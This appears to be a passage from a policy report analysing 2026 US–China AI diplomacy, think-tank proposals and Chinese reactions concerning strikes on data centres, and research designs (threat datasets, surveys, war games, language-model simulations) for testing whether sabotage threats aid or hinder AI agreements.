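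Relations were tense in the meantime. After Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent held high-level talks with China in late July, a person familiar with them complained that Beijing was trying to deter lawful American security measures and warned that China's escalations "will have consequences", according to Axios' *Bessent sets stage for Xi visit in high-level China talk* (2026). The warning was anonymous and concerned economic measures, but it came from someone much closer to the negotiations than any think tank, and the plan for AI talks survived it.

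### A proposal to plan for strikes

On 27 August the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank with close ties to past administrations, published *Superpowers and AGI* (2026). Its author, Jacob Stokes, had been a national security official under President Obama. Stokes assumed that artificial general intelligence (AGI) was imminent or already existed, without predicting when it would arrive, and asked how it would change the US–China rivalry.

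Much of the report is cautious. Stokes argues that AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance, because a state would still have to turn it into wealth, power and influence. He finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but is not yet the "North Star" for China's AI community that it is in Silicon Valley. He recommends creating diplomatic channels on AI with both allies and China. He also wants officials to rehearse scenarios in which Washington might intervene to stop China from reaching AGI, and to prepare to steal the technology if China gets it first.

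The report's full text discusses military strikes, but its summary doesn't mention them, and some readers who looked only at the summary concluded that the press had invented them. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quotes passages saying that a state that had fallen behind could sabotage the leader's systems through infiltration or cyberattack, which Stokes thinks might not provoke large-scale retaliation. The state could also go further, since "Data centers can be bombed with conventional munitions". According to the French technology site Developpez.com, Stokes calls bombing the most dangerous option and the one most likely to lead to war.

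Stokes returned to the subject at an online event on 3 September, saying that the Defense Department, the National Security Agency (NSA) and others should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify such measures.

William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, a Washington nonprofit, replied that attacking data centres over how China might or might not use them would be "the height of recklessness" and could start a shooting war between two nuclear powers. His criticism is strongest against a preventive strike, which Stokes also considered, because the evidence of a data centre's purpose would then be weakest.

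Planning for a strike differs from threatening one, and Stokes did not speak for the government. But if Chinese officials did treat the report as a threat, it was a poor one by the standards of deterrence theory, because the feared outcome in Stokes's scenario is China reaching AGI first, and China could be sure of avoiding an attack only by staying behind. Under MAIM, threats target a bid for dominance by any state, including the United States, so Beijing could reasonably find a threat against a Chinese lead alone more alarming.

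Stokes was not against negotiation, however. In May, Stokes and Remler (2026) had urged Trump to raise military AI with Xi. They argued that successful talks would make war between the superpowers less likely, and that if China refused or grandstanded, Washington would at least look responsible.

### What Chinese commentators said

Chinese media reported the story within a day of the event. Guancha, a nationalist news site, acknowledged that a think tank's report was not a government decision but argued that discussing strikes in public was enough to poison the atmosphere. Kankan News, a Shanghai outlet, interviewed an AI researcher, Peng Jiahao, under a headline that attributed the talk of attacks to American desperation.

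The harshest reply came from Hu Xijin, the retired editor of the *Global Times*, a Communist Party newspaper. In an essay of 4 September, he argued that China should treat a strike on its data centres as a declaration of war and retaliate without hesitation. He wanted China to hit American bases and data centres in the Asia-Pacific first, but thought this would not be enough and that it should also hit targets in the United States, perhaps with conventional warheads on intercontinental missiles. He also wanted China to have more than 1,000 usable nuclear warheads as soon as possible.

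Hu was defending deterrence, much as American supporters of sabotage threats do. He wrote that he did not want war, and that the two countries were more likely to avoid one if China took a firmer attitude and prepared better. He also refused to treat Stokes as a lone extremist, because former officials at American think tanks often return to government. An American hawk could use Hu's essay in the same way, as proof that influential people in China want more nuclear weapons and are ready to strike American soil.

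Hu noted that he had made the same demand about nuclear weapons many times before, and the Pentagon already expected China to pass 1,000 warheads by 2030. At most, the CNAS report gave him a new argument. One would expect a foreign threat to help hardliners in this way, but there is no sign that Hu's essay changed anyone's mind in the government.

None of these reactions was an official statement. Hu said he was writing as a private citizen and that officials in both countries avoid such talk in public. Beijing has a lot of control over the press, so it presumably did not mind these articles appearing. But a government can easily tolerate an angry essay while preparing for a summit.

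The coverage also shows how a message can become more threatening when it is reported secondhand. Guancha relied on an article in the *South China Morning Post*, and neither Guancha nor Hu mentioned that Stokes had recommended AI diplomacy with China. If a government combined a threat with an offer, the other country's public might hear only the threat.

### What the two governments agreed in September

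Xi visited the United States from 23 to 25 September. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the two governments' announcements, which gave similar results in slightly different words. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange to take place by November, and a communication channel for "SI incidents". China's State Council announced the same two things but used the term AI instead of SI. *Urgent* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, also referred only to AI.

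The White House called the talks a "super intelligence" dialogue because Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and had proposed "super intelligence" as a new name for the whole technology. The dialogue is therefore about AI in general, and its name doesn't show that the two governments have agreed to limit systems far better than humans. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) also uses the White House's name.

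If a Chinese training run failed and Chinese officials suspected the NSA, they could use the incident channel to ask Washington before retaliating, though they might not believe the answer. But the sentences announcing the channel don't define an incident or oblige either side to report one.

The two countries also agreed to speed up work on crisis communications between their armed forces. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) found no major breakthroughs at the summit, although analysts valued the working groups as a way to keep disputes from escalating. The outcome was still slightly better than Stokes had expected three weeks earlier, when he said the best case was for both sides to find the talks "constructive".

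### Shenzhen in November

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, where China was hosting the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that they held hands and hugged briefly, but that disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved.

EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) and Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) both report that Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi wanted the two countries to tackle its security risks together. Trump nevertheless said they had agreed on the need for some guardrails. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), he also said they had discussed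 superintelligence with great interest, though without defining it.

The next day, Bessent made the most specific claim when he told CNBC that the leaders had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This would go well beyond the 2024 announcements, which covered only nuclear launches. But Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reports that neither side has explained how the agreement would work.

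| Subject | American account | Chinese account | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Regular talks (September) | A "Super Intelligence Dialogue", meeting next by November | An "AI Dialogue", meeting next in November | Both governments put it in writing |
| Incident channel (September) | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" | Both governments put it in writing |
| Guardrails (November) | Trump said some were needed | Xi called for joint work on security risks | No published details |
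| Humans in military decisions (November) | Bessent said the leaders had agreed on this | Xi called for keeping AI under human control | Neither side has explained how it would work |

None of these measures limits how powerful an AI system either country may build, or requires a government to say where its chips are or admit an inspector.

### Chip controls as a test of pressure

Export controls are better evidence of how China responds to pressure than a think tank's report, because the American government actually imposed them and they hurt China. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces them from autumn 2022, when the Biden administration began trying to cut Chinese firms off from the most advanced AI hardware. In April 2025 the Trump administration also banned sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier rules. It later reversed that ban and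 loosened other controls.

Asia Times (2026) describes a consensus among Chinese commentators that more curbs will backfire by pushing Chinese firms towards self-sufficiency. Some of Beijing's decisions support this. In 2024 it set up a third state investment fund for the chip industry, worth 344 billion yuan and larger than either of the first two. In 2026 it steered companies away from Nvidia's H200 chips even after Washington had cleared some of those companies to buy them.

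But the first of those funds dates from 2014, eight years before the main American controls. China already wanted its own chip industry, so the controls probably led it to move faster and spend more, without changing its aim. The controls also gave Chinese companies a reason to buy domestic chips, since an American supplier might be cut off at any time.

China wants to make its own advanced chips but still relies on foreign ones. *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, from Perry World House at the University of Pennsylvania, judges that China cannot make enough high-quality chips and that even its best ones lag behind foreign rivals. DeepSeek used Nvidia chips to train the model that surprised Washington in early 2025, and ByteDance and Alibaba have trained models on American chips in other countries. US export controls may therefore have slowed Chinese AI while strengthening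 China's determination to escape them. Nobody can separate these effects cleanly, because what China would have done without the controls is unknown.

The chip controls have not stopped China from talking. Biden and Xi launched their AI dialogue in November 2023, a month after Washington tightened them. In 2026 the Trump administration imposed new curbs on AI chips just before the Shenzhen meeting, and Xi still attended. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) quotes analysts who think the curbs could still strain the détente.

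There is also little sign that the export controls led China to negotiate limits on AI. The clearest exchange of economic pressure came in the autumn of 2025. In September, Washington extended its export restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms on its blacklists. In October, Beijing announced sweeping controls on rare earths, the metals that manufacturers need for magnets and many electronic parts. Trump and Xi met in South Korea at the end of that month, and each government suspended its new measure for a year. The pressure did lead to a deal, but the deal mainly suspended these new restrictions and put no limits on AI.

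Each side can also claim that its own strength made the other negotiate. According to Asia Times, Chinese state media and commentators said Washington had asked for the September talks because it feared losing the AI race. They pointed to the AI partnerships China formed with 28 countries at a July conference in Shanghai. An American official could just as easily say that China came because it needed chips.

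Chip controls have one advantage over sabotage as a means of pressure, in that a government can relax them in stages and the other side can see the chips become available. The US could offer to relax them in return for limits on AI, though it would then be selling China the hardware that the limits were supposed to restrict.

### Accusations of sabotage and a real attack

China has formally accused the United States of preparing something close to sabotage, although not against an AI project. On 19 October 2025 its Ministry of State Security said the NSA had broken into the National Time Service Center in Xi'an, which provides the standard time that Chinese phone networks, banks and power companies rely on. The ministry said the NSA began stealing data from employees' phones in 2022 and later used stolen passwords to enter the centre's computers. It said the agency then used 42 cyberattack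 tools and tried to reach the high-precision timing system, which could have allowed it to prepare to disable that system. The American embassy in Beijing did not address the accusation directly and called China the most active cyber threat to the United States.

Trump and Xi met in South Korea eleven days later, so a government ministry's accusation of real preparations did not prevent a summit. But the ministry chose to publish it during a trade dispute, shortly before the leaders were due to meet. It could have been trying to gain an advantage in the talks rather than end them. Outsiders also can't easily check its evidence.

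American agencies have made similar accusations. In February 2024 they warned that Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group, had entered the networks of American energy, water, transport and communications companies so that it could disrupt them in a crisis. If both accusations are true, Hendrycks and Khoja are right that agencies prepare for sabotage without waiting for anyone to recommend it. The two governments kept meeting, though neither had publicly tied its alleged preparations to a demand about AI.

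In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its war with the United States. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) warns that adversaries may increasingly target such sites to harm a rival.

The attacks showed that a state at war can hit large, commercially owned data centres within its range. They are much weaker evidence about threats of sabotage in peacetime. Iran was already fighting the United States, so it did not risk starting a war, and it was not trying to stop anyone from building a superintelligence. The data centres it hit were just across the Gulf, whereas an attacker would have to get through a nuclear power's defences to reach one deep inside China or the United States. However, Hu's first targets, American data centres in the Asia-Pacific region, would be much more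 like the ones Iran hit.

### Would anyone have noticed the damage?

Leaders rarely cancel a summit over a think tank's report, so the fact that the September meeting went ahead is only weak evidence that talk of strikes does no harm. Suppose an observer thought it equally likely that such talk harms diplomacy and that it doesn't, and put the chance of losing the meeting at 20 percent if it does and 5 percent if it doesn't. After the meeting took place, the observer's estimate that the talk is harmful should fall only from 50 to 46 percent.

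Beijing suspends talks over some American actions, as it did in 2024 when it halted nuclear arms control talks over US arms sales to Taiwan. It probably treated the CNAS report differently because the report, unlike those sales, was not government policy. If a president announced that the United States would bomb any Chinese data centre close to AGI, Beijing might respond more as it did in 2024.

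The CNAS report doesn't deserve credit for the agreements either. Trump and Xi had ordered the AI channel in May, three months before the report came out, and officials were planning the September talks by July. The two governments had another reason to act, because prominent people in technology and politics had spent weeks calling for stricter regulation of AI, and a channel for incidents was an easy way to respond.

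Talk of attacking data centres could have damaged the negotiations without anyone outside the two governments knowing. For example, Chinese negotiators might have been ready to discuss a list of large data centres, then quietly dropped the idea after reading that Americans wanted to work out which ones to bomb. There is no evidence that this happened, but a joint announcement would look the same either way.

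The harm that critics of sabotage threats fear most would appear when one government asked to see inside the other's data centres, and the agreements of 2026 have not gone that far. They include only a dialogue and an incident channel, neither of which would help anyone choose a target, so even a Chinese security official who took Stokes's proposal entirely seriously could have approved them.

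## What research could show whether threats help or hinder agreement?

The AI talks of 2026 are a single case, and neither government openly threatened the other's AI projects during them. For firmer evidence, researchers could compare how often rivals reached a deal in many past disputes with and without threats. That comparison can mislead even if every record is accurate, because of a selection effect: the disputes in which governments make threats already differ from the others.

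### How a helpful threat can look harmful

Suppose there are 100 disputes, 50 hard and 50 easy. Without threats, the rivals would reach a deal in 20 percent of the hard disputes and 60 percent of the easy ones. A threat raises the chance of a deal by 10 percentage points in every dispute. Governments mostly threaten stubborn rivals, so they make threats in 40 of the hard disputes and 10 of the easy ones.

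| Disputes | Deals after a threat | Deals without a threat |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hard | 12 of 40 (30%) | 2 of 10 (20%) |
| Easy | 7 of 10 (70%) | 24 of 40 (60%) |
| All | 19 of 50 (38%) | 26 of 50 (52%) |

Threats raise the chance of a deal in both kinds of dispute, but anyone who saw only the totals would think they lower it by 14 percentage points.

Selection can also make harmful threats look helpful. Suppose instead that a threat lowers the chance of a deal by 10 percentage points in every dispute, and that governments make threats mainly where they expect little resistance, in 40 of the easy disputes and 10 of the hard ones. Deals then follow in 42 percent of the threatened cases and 28 percent of the others. Either pattern is possible with AI, because a government might threaten only after talks had failed, or only when its rival already wanted a way out of the race.

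The usual remedy is to sort disputes into hard and easy groups and compare only within each group. Researchers would have to judge how hard each dispute was without being swayed by how it ended, and fairly modest errors would distort the result. If they misclassified one in five disputes in the first example, threats would still seem to lower the chance of a deal by about 8 percentage points in each group.

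### What 210 military threats show

*Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (Sechser, 2011) collects 210 episodes in which one or more states explicitly demanded that another state change something and threatened military force if it refused. The target complied fully in 87 of them (41.4 percent). Sechser also compared success rates for different kinds of threat, but warned that such simple comparisons can't replace a fuller analysis.

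| Threats in which the challenger | Number | Full compliance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spent more on its military than the target | 163 | 36.2% |
| Spent less | 47 | 59.6% |
| Had nuclear weapons when the target did not | 33 | 18.2% |
| Had no such advantage | 177 | 45.8% |
| Moved troops or staged manoeuvres | 162 | 50.0% |
| Did neither | 48 | 12.5% |

Selection may explain why stronger states' threats succeed less often, since it would be odd if military strength itself made threats less persuasive. A weak state probably makes a threat only when it has a good chance of success, while a strong one can risk threatening a stubborn target. In *Compelling with the Bomb*, Downes and Glaser (2024) similarly argue that because states already know roughly who has nuclear weapons, the weapons affect which crises begin as well as how they end. Downes and Glaser count a 30 percent success rate for nuclear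 compellence. *Standoffs*, a book chapter that analyses more than 200 explicit threats, found that nuclear-armed states succeeded no more often than others.

Sechser's alternative explanation is that a target facing a powerful challenger worries more about its reputation and so has more reason to stand firm. A greater ability to sabotage AI projects might still make a threat more effective if selection explains the pattern, but it could make the target more stubborn if Sechser is right. The totals are consistent with both explanations.

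Like the tallies in Pauly's book, the dataset can't show whether making threats works better than making none. In the invented example, it would supply only the middle column of the table. Full compliance with a demand also differs from a negotiated limit that both sides can check, although some of the demands concerned weapons inspectors.

Many of the threats that strategists discuss for AI would not qualify for Sechser's dataset. It excludes warnings against things the target has not yet done, such as China's 1950 warning to the United States not to cross into North Korea. It would therefore exclude an American threat against fully automated AI research if China had not begun such research. It also excludes threats against organizations other than states, so a Chinese threat aimed only at an American AI company would not count. A threat to corrupt a training run probably would not count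 either, because the dataset includes only threats of military force.

The dataset includes private threats only if someone later revealed them, as happened with Robert Kennedy's warning to the Soviet ambassador during the Cuban missile crisis. Adding 20 threats that stayed secret would raise the success rate from 41 percent to about 47 percent if they all worked, or lower it to about 38 percent if they all failed. Covert sabotage would produce many more private threats than ordinary military disputes do, so the error could be much larger for AI.

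The most successful threats may never need to be made. If China decided against a secret AI project because it guessed how the United States would react, researchers would have no demand to record. But they could not count every project that China never started as a success for deterrence, since China may not have wanted one. Lebow and Stein (1990) raised this objection to two well-known studies of deterrence, arguing that it is hard to identify successes or to know what a possible attacker intended.

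Very few of the threats resemble one between the United States and China. Sechser divides the episodes into 242 pairs of challenger and target, and a major power threatened another major power in only 20 of them. China was the most frequent target, but mainly because Japan threatened it often in the 1930s.

### Which nuclear programmes do states attack?

Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, built a dataset closer to AI sabotage. It covers the occasions between 1941 and 2000 when a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of a country without nuclear weapons. Actual attacks are uncommon. In *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, Fuhrmann counts more than a dozen since 1941.

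States were more likely to attack, or seriously consider it, if they believed the other country might use nuclear weapons or behave aggressively in other ways. Possible retaliation or international condemnation did not seem to deter them. Fox and colleagues later reran Fuhrmann and Kreps's analysis with the original data and code and got the same estimate for the effect of violent conflict. This rules out a calculation error, but not a mistake in how the cases were chosen or described.

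Attackers choose the countries they fear most, and those countries may be the ones most likely to hide their work and refuse inspectors anyway. A researcher who compared Iraq after Israel's 1981 raid on the Osirak reactor with countries that nobody bombed could easily blame the raid for secrecy and hostility that already existed.

Fuhrmann and Kreps set out to explain why states attack, so their main results don't show whether attacks or threats led to agreements. Their dataset can include a plan that a government considered and dropped, but only if records of it have come to light. It would miss a country that gave up its programme before anyone began planning an attack. None of the targets had nuclear weapons, but the United States and China both do, so the finding that retaliation did not deter attackers is a poor guide to whether either would bomb the other's data centres.

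### Following one decision through the records

Historians and political scientists can also study a single case closely through process tracing. They work out what each possible explanation implies about who knew what, when and why they acted, and then look for records that would contradict it. For example, Kim Jong Un refused every offer during the worst threats of 2017, which counts against fear as his main reason for negotiating later.

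Suppose China agrees to inspections of its largest data centres two months after an official American threat to sabotage them. Supporters of the threat will say it worked. The records might show whether that is true, or they might be inconclusive.

| What the records contain | What it would mean |
| --- | --- |
| A complete Chinese offer of inspections, dated before anyone in Beijing expected a threat | The threat did not produce the offer, though it may have sped up the deal |
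| Proof that China's leaders did not learn of the threat until after they had decided | The threat did not cause the decision |
| Minutes in which ministers who had opposed inspections change their minds and give the threat as their reason | The threat very probably helped |
| A speech by the American president crediting the threat | Almost nothing, since a president would probably say this in any case |

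The date leaders began to expect a threat matters more than the date they received it. Japan's leaders, for example, knew for a year that American trade restrictions might be coming.

The claim that threats hinder agreement should be tested in the same way. If China's security ministry took over the AI talks a week after an American threat, that would fit the argument that threats strengthen hardliners. But if the order for the change was signed a month before anyone expected the threat, the threat could not have caused it. A memo that withdrew an offer to list data centres, and gave the risk of American bombing as the reason, would be close to proof that the threat did harm.

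Documents that give a threat as the reason for an agreement are rare, so finding one is much more informative than failing to find one. Suppose a historian thinks there is an even chance that a threat worked. A minister's memo giving the threat as the reason for agreeing might turn up 30 percent of the time if it did work and 2 percent of the time if it didn't. Finding the memo should raise the historian's estimate to 94 percent, while finding nothing should lower it only to 42 percent.

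Governments keep records of covert sabotage secret for decades, and historians may never see the Chinese ones. Officials also write some documents to make themselves look good. Each government could partly remedy these problems by letting a few historians with security clearance interview officials soon after a crisis and seal the transcripts for ten or twenty years. Memories would be fresh, and officials would have less reason to tailor their answers to the current dispute.

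### How many people does a survey need?

A survey experiment avoids the selection effect because the researcher decides at random who reads about a threat. Any other differences between the groups are due to chance, and they are small if there are enough respondents. The earlier experiments on the East China Sea and on Chinese concessions show that this method can work, but they didn't test a demand to limit AI.

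The number of respondents depends on how small an effect the researcher wants to detect. Suppose 50 percent of people would support admitting foreign inspectors to data centres if there were no threat, and 55 percent would after a threat. Researchers usually want an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference, known as 80 percent power, and a 5 percent risk of a false alarm if there is none. The number of people needed in each group is then roughly

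7.85 × [0.50 × 0.50 + 0.55 × 0.45] ÷ 0.05²

which comes to between 1,560 and 1,570, depending on the exact formula. A shift from 50 to 60 percent would need only about 385 people per group. Experiments with a few hundred people in each group can therefore detect the outrage that follows a pilot's death, but they could easily miss the effect of a threat.

Finding out whether a threat works better with an offer is even harder. Researchers would need four versions of the story, one with a threat, one with an offer, one with both and one with neither. They would then compare the threat's effect with and without an offer. Each of these effects has its own margin of error, so detecting a five-point difference between them would take about 3,140 people per version, or more than 12,500 altogether.

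Surveys of elite samples, meaning officials and experts, would be more relevant to covert threats that the public never hears about, but these samples are necessarily small. If researchers split a sample the size of Cerny and Truex's, nearly 500 people, into two equal groups, they could reliably detect only shifts of about 12 points or more. They could collect more data from each person by asking about several disputes and including the threat in some of them at random, but respondents might then guess what the study was about.

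Foreign researchers are very unlikely to be able to survey enough senior Chinese officials. Retired officials and scholars who advise the government would be easier to reach, but they may be more open to foreigners than the people who run China's security agencies, where critics expect threats to have the strongest effect.

### What war games can and can't show

In a war game, players take the roles of officials and respond to an unfolding crisis. Unlike survey respondents, they can argue, bargain and react to what an opponent does. A researcher can turn the game into an experiment by having many groups play the same scenario and randomly choosing which ones face a threat of sabotage.

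In RAND's Day After AGI exercises, for example, players face an acute crisis for the United States that is also a sign of how AI might transform the world. Someone playing the president's national security adviser leads the discussion. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. Players who thought the first country to build AGI would gain an advantage wanted a more aggressive response.

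That is useful because it identifies a belief that may drive support for sabotage. But the players already held the belief when they arrived, and people who see AI as a winner-takes-all race may be more hawkish in general. A randomised version would give half the groups an intelligence report saying that the first to build AGI would gain a lasting lead, and the other half a report saying that rivals would soon catch up.

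Six runs of a negotiation game would be far too few for such a test. The players in a run influence one another, so each run counts as one observation however many people take part. Suppose all three runs with a threat ended without a deal and all three without a threat ended with one. If threats had no effect, chance would still separate three deals and three failures this completely, in one direction or the other, one time in ten. To detect even a large change, from deals in 40 percent of runs to deals in 70 percent, researchers would need about 40 runs of each version. With two teams of five in each run, that means about 800 players.

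Well-qualified players are hard to find in such numbers. The Hoover Institution's AI GONE AWRY game, which Schneider, Lamparth and Trinkunas documented in its archive, ran from August 2023 to November 2024. It asked people from government, the armed forces, industry and universities how they would use a new AI tool in a crisis between the United States and China over Taiwan.

Repeating a game can also show how much its outcome depends on who plays. RAND ran four sessions, each with different players, of another scenario about an AI that controls robots, drones, and water and power systems. If groups given the same information reached very different decisions, a policy that worked on one group of leaders might fail with the next.

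Games with players from both countries can expose misunderstandings that a game among Americans would not. Swaine (2026), in *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability*, describes a private simulation in which the American team thought it was showing restraint, but the Chinese team saw preparations for combat. One simulation can't show how common such mistakes are, but it does show that researchers should ask the target what it thought the threat meant instead of relying on the threatener's account.

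*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) draws on the experience of people who ran Intelligence Rising, a game about competition to build advanced AI. Facilitators notice things that the official results leave out, so their impressions are a good source of ideas to test. But facilitators also shape the games they watch.

War games cannot reproduce the stakes of a real dispute, in which a minister who gives in may lose office. They also compress years into hours, which leaves little time for a security agency to build up its budget or for a government to move its data centres underground. They are therefore better for testing how people interpret a threat than for testing its long-term effect on secrecy or on the balance of power inside a government.

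### Language models as players

Researchers could cheaply run thousands of games with language models in place of human players. In League and Dawson (2026), *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, AI players control two nuclear-armed countries with a bitter border dispute. According to the paper's full title, nobody knows where AI escalation comes from. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) reports that leading models reason in sophisticated ways in simulated nuclear crises, but a model can reason well about a crisis without behaving as a frightened government would.

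The result of a simulation can depend on which model is used. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 1,535 short scenarios to see whether they make choices that are good for everyone involved. In one, a defence minister must either accept verifiable limits on autonomous weapons or deploy them quickly, without knowing what a rival will do. Claude Opus 4.5 chose the limits and Grok 4.1 Fast chose deployment. Across the 490 scenarios structured as a prisoner's dilemma, Claude chose the option that was best for both sides 98 percent of the time and Grok only 2 percent. Running a thousand games with either model would measure that model's behaviour precisely but would provide very little evidence about how the US or Chinese government would act.

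Such studies can also be hard to repeat. When Cobben and colleagues reran part of the test, the providers of Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro had already withdrawn both models.

To find out whether models behave like people, researchers have to give both the same game. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) gave six models and a group of business students the same briefings and lists of possible actions in four geopolitical simulations. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), in which eight models play out a dispute over Greenland, has no human comparison. It acknowledges that different payoffs, or even different labels for the actions, could change the results, and it proposes having policy students or experts play the same game next. Either group would be a better guide than the models alone, though neither would have a minister's responsibilities.

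In *Red Kraken*, a game about sabotage from the think tank CSIS, a bipartisan group of people played Washington during a crisis over Taiwan in 2027. An AI agent trained on Chinese military doctrine and more than 150 known Chinese cyber operations played Beijing. Each side had a limited number of tokens to spread across ten targets, including ports, freight railways and airports. An agent trained on past operations may be good at imitating how China attacks, but it has much less evidence for predicting whether China would admit inspectors to avoid being attacked, since that situation has never arisen.

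For now, language models are most useful for preparing studies of people. If several models misread a threat in the same way, its wording is probably unclear, and researchers can fix it before recruiting 800 players. Researchers can also use models to find alternatives to test. Cobben and colleagues tried changing the rules of their scenarios to encourage better choices, and mediation helped most. A human version of the AI dispute could include a mediator in some games and a threat in others.

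### A study of threats over AI

None of these methods can follow a real threat over AI from the day a government makes it. A study that does should begin before the next serious threat, because otherwise each side of the debate could pick whichever later events support its view. The researchers would first publish a list of indicators and rules for measuring them. They would then ask people who don't know the study's purpose to do the counting, using the same rules for the United States and China.

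| Indicator | What to record | What would suggest progress towards limits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Meetings held | Official talks on AI, who attends and what they discuss | Talks move from general risks to particular limits |
| Disclosures offered | Offers to reveal sites, numbers of chips or accidents | New offers that the other side can check |
| Secrecy | Travel bans on researchers, unpublished technical work, chips with no known owner | Less hiding than in comparison cases |
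| Hardening | New protection at known sites, and signs of undeclared ones | Protection without concealment |
| Budgets | Money for verification and for attacking AI projects | Verification grows faster |
| Official language | How often leaders call AI a matter of national survival | Such language becomes rarer |

Meetings are the easiest of these to count but the least informative, because governments can meet regularly without agreeing to anything. Researchers need to decide in advance how to interpret hardening, because supporters and critics of threats interpret it so differently. A sensible test would be whether inspectors could still find the hardened site.

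The researchers would also record who made each threat, whether it was public, what it demanded, whether the target could comply, and what the threatener promised in return. They would include the CNAS report of August 2026, but as a proposal from outside government. CNAS divides the path to AGI into phases, according to whether each country is pursuing it, is on the verge of it or already has it. CNAS warns that the phases might blur together, but the researchers should still record the phase, because a threat may work differently when one country is about to succeed. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash set out a wider framework of variables that affect the danger of preventive war. Researchers could use it to judge how hard each dispute was to settle before anyone made a threat.

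The study would need similar cases without a threat. AI projects may become more secretive as they become more valuable, so a change in the months after a threat might have happened anyway. The comparison cases could be China's dealings on AI with countries that have not threatened it, or talks between Washington and Beijing about a different technology, such as biotechnology.

Suppose China offers eight disclosures about AI in the year before an American threat and four in the year after. Over the same period, its disclosures about biotechnology fall from eight to six. If AI disclosures would otherwise have followed the same trend, the threat accounts for two of the four lost disclosures. Numbers this small could also change by chance. The two fields might also have followed different trends without the threat, so researchers should check whether disclosures in the two fields rose and fell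 together in earlier years.

Leaked sabotage plans could provide a better test than deliberate threats. A government usually chooses when to make a threat, and it may wait until talks are already failing. If a journalist revealed a secret sabotage plan on a date neither government had chosen, the timing would be less likely to depend on how negotiations were going, so researchers could more easily tell whether the threat affected the talks. They would have to exclude leaks by officials trying to wreck a negotiation.

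### Results that should change minds

Supporters and critics of sabotage threats should say beforehand which results would count against their views. Those who agree with *Superintelligence Strategy* should lower their confidence if clear official threats lead to more hidden sites than in the comparison cases without slowing automated AI research. They should also lower it if governments withdraw offers of inspection and cite the threat as the reason in internal records. They could blame a failure on the threat being too weak only if they had said in advance how strong it needed to be.

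Critics who side with Mazarr should become less confident if a government that had long refused inspectors admits them after being threatened, and its records show that the threat changed officials' minds. They should also become less confident if secrecy grows just as fast where nobody has made a threat, or if a rival responds to a long period of verified restraint by speeding up a hidden project. Patell and Guest add that restraint may only have to last until the strategic situation changes. Tests of restraint should therefore specify how long it is supposed to work, so that critics don't judge it after that period has ended and supporters can't keep asking for more time.

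Both sides could also attach probabilities to their predictions. Suppose supporters say there is a 60 percent chance that a particular kind of threat will lead to new, checkable disclosures within two years, and critics say 20 percent. An observer who began undecided should become 75 percent confident in the supporters if the disclosures come, and only 33 percent confident if they don't. Three such threats, each followed by disclosures, would raise the observer's confidence to 96 percent if they were independent tests. Three warnings in the same crisis would count as little more than one.
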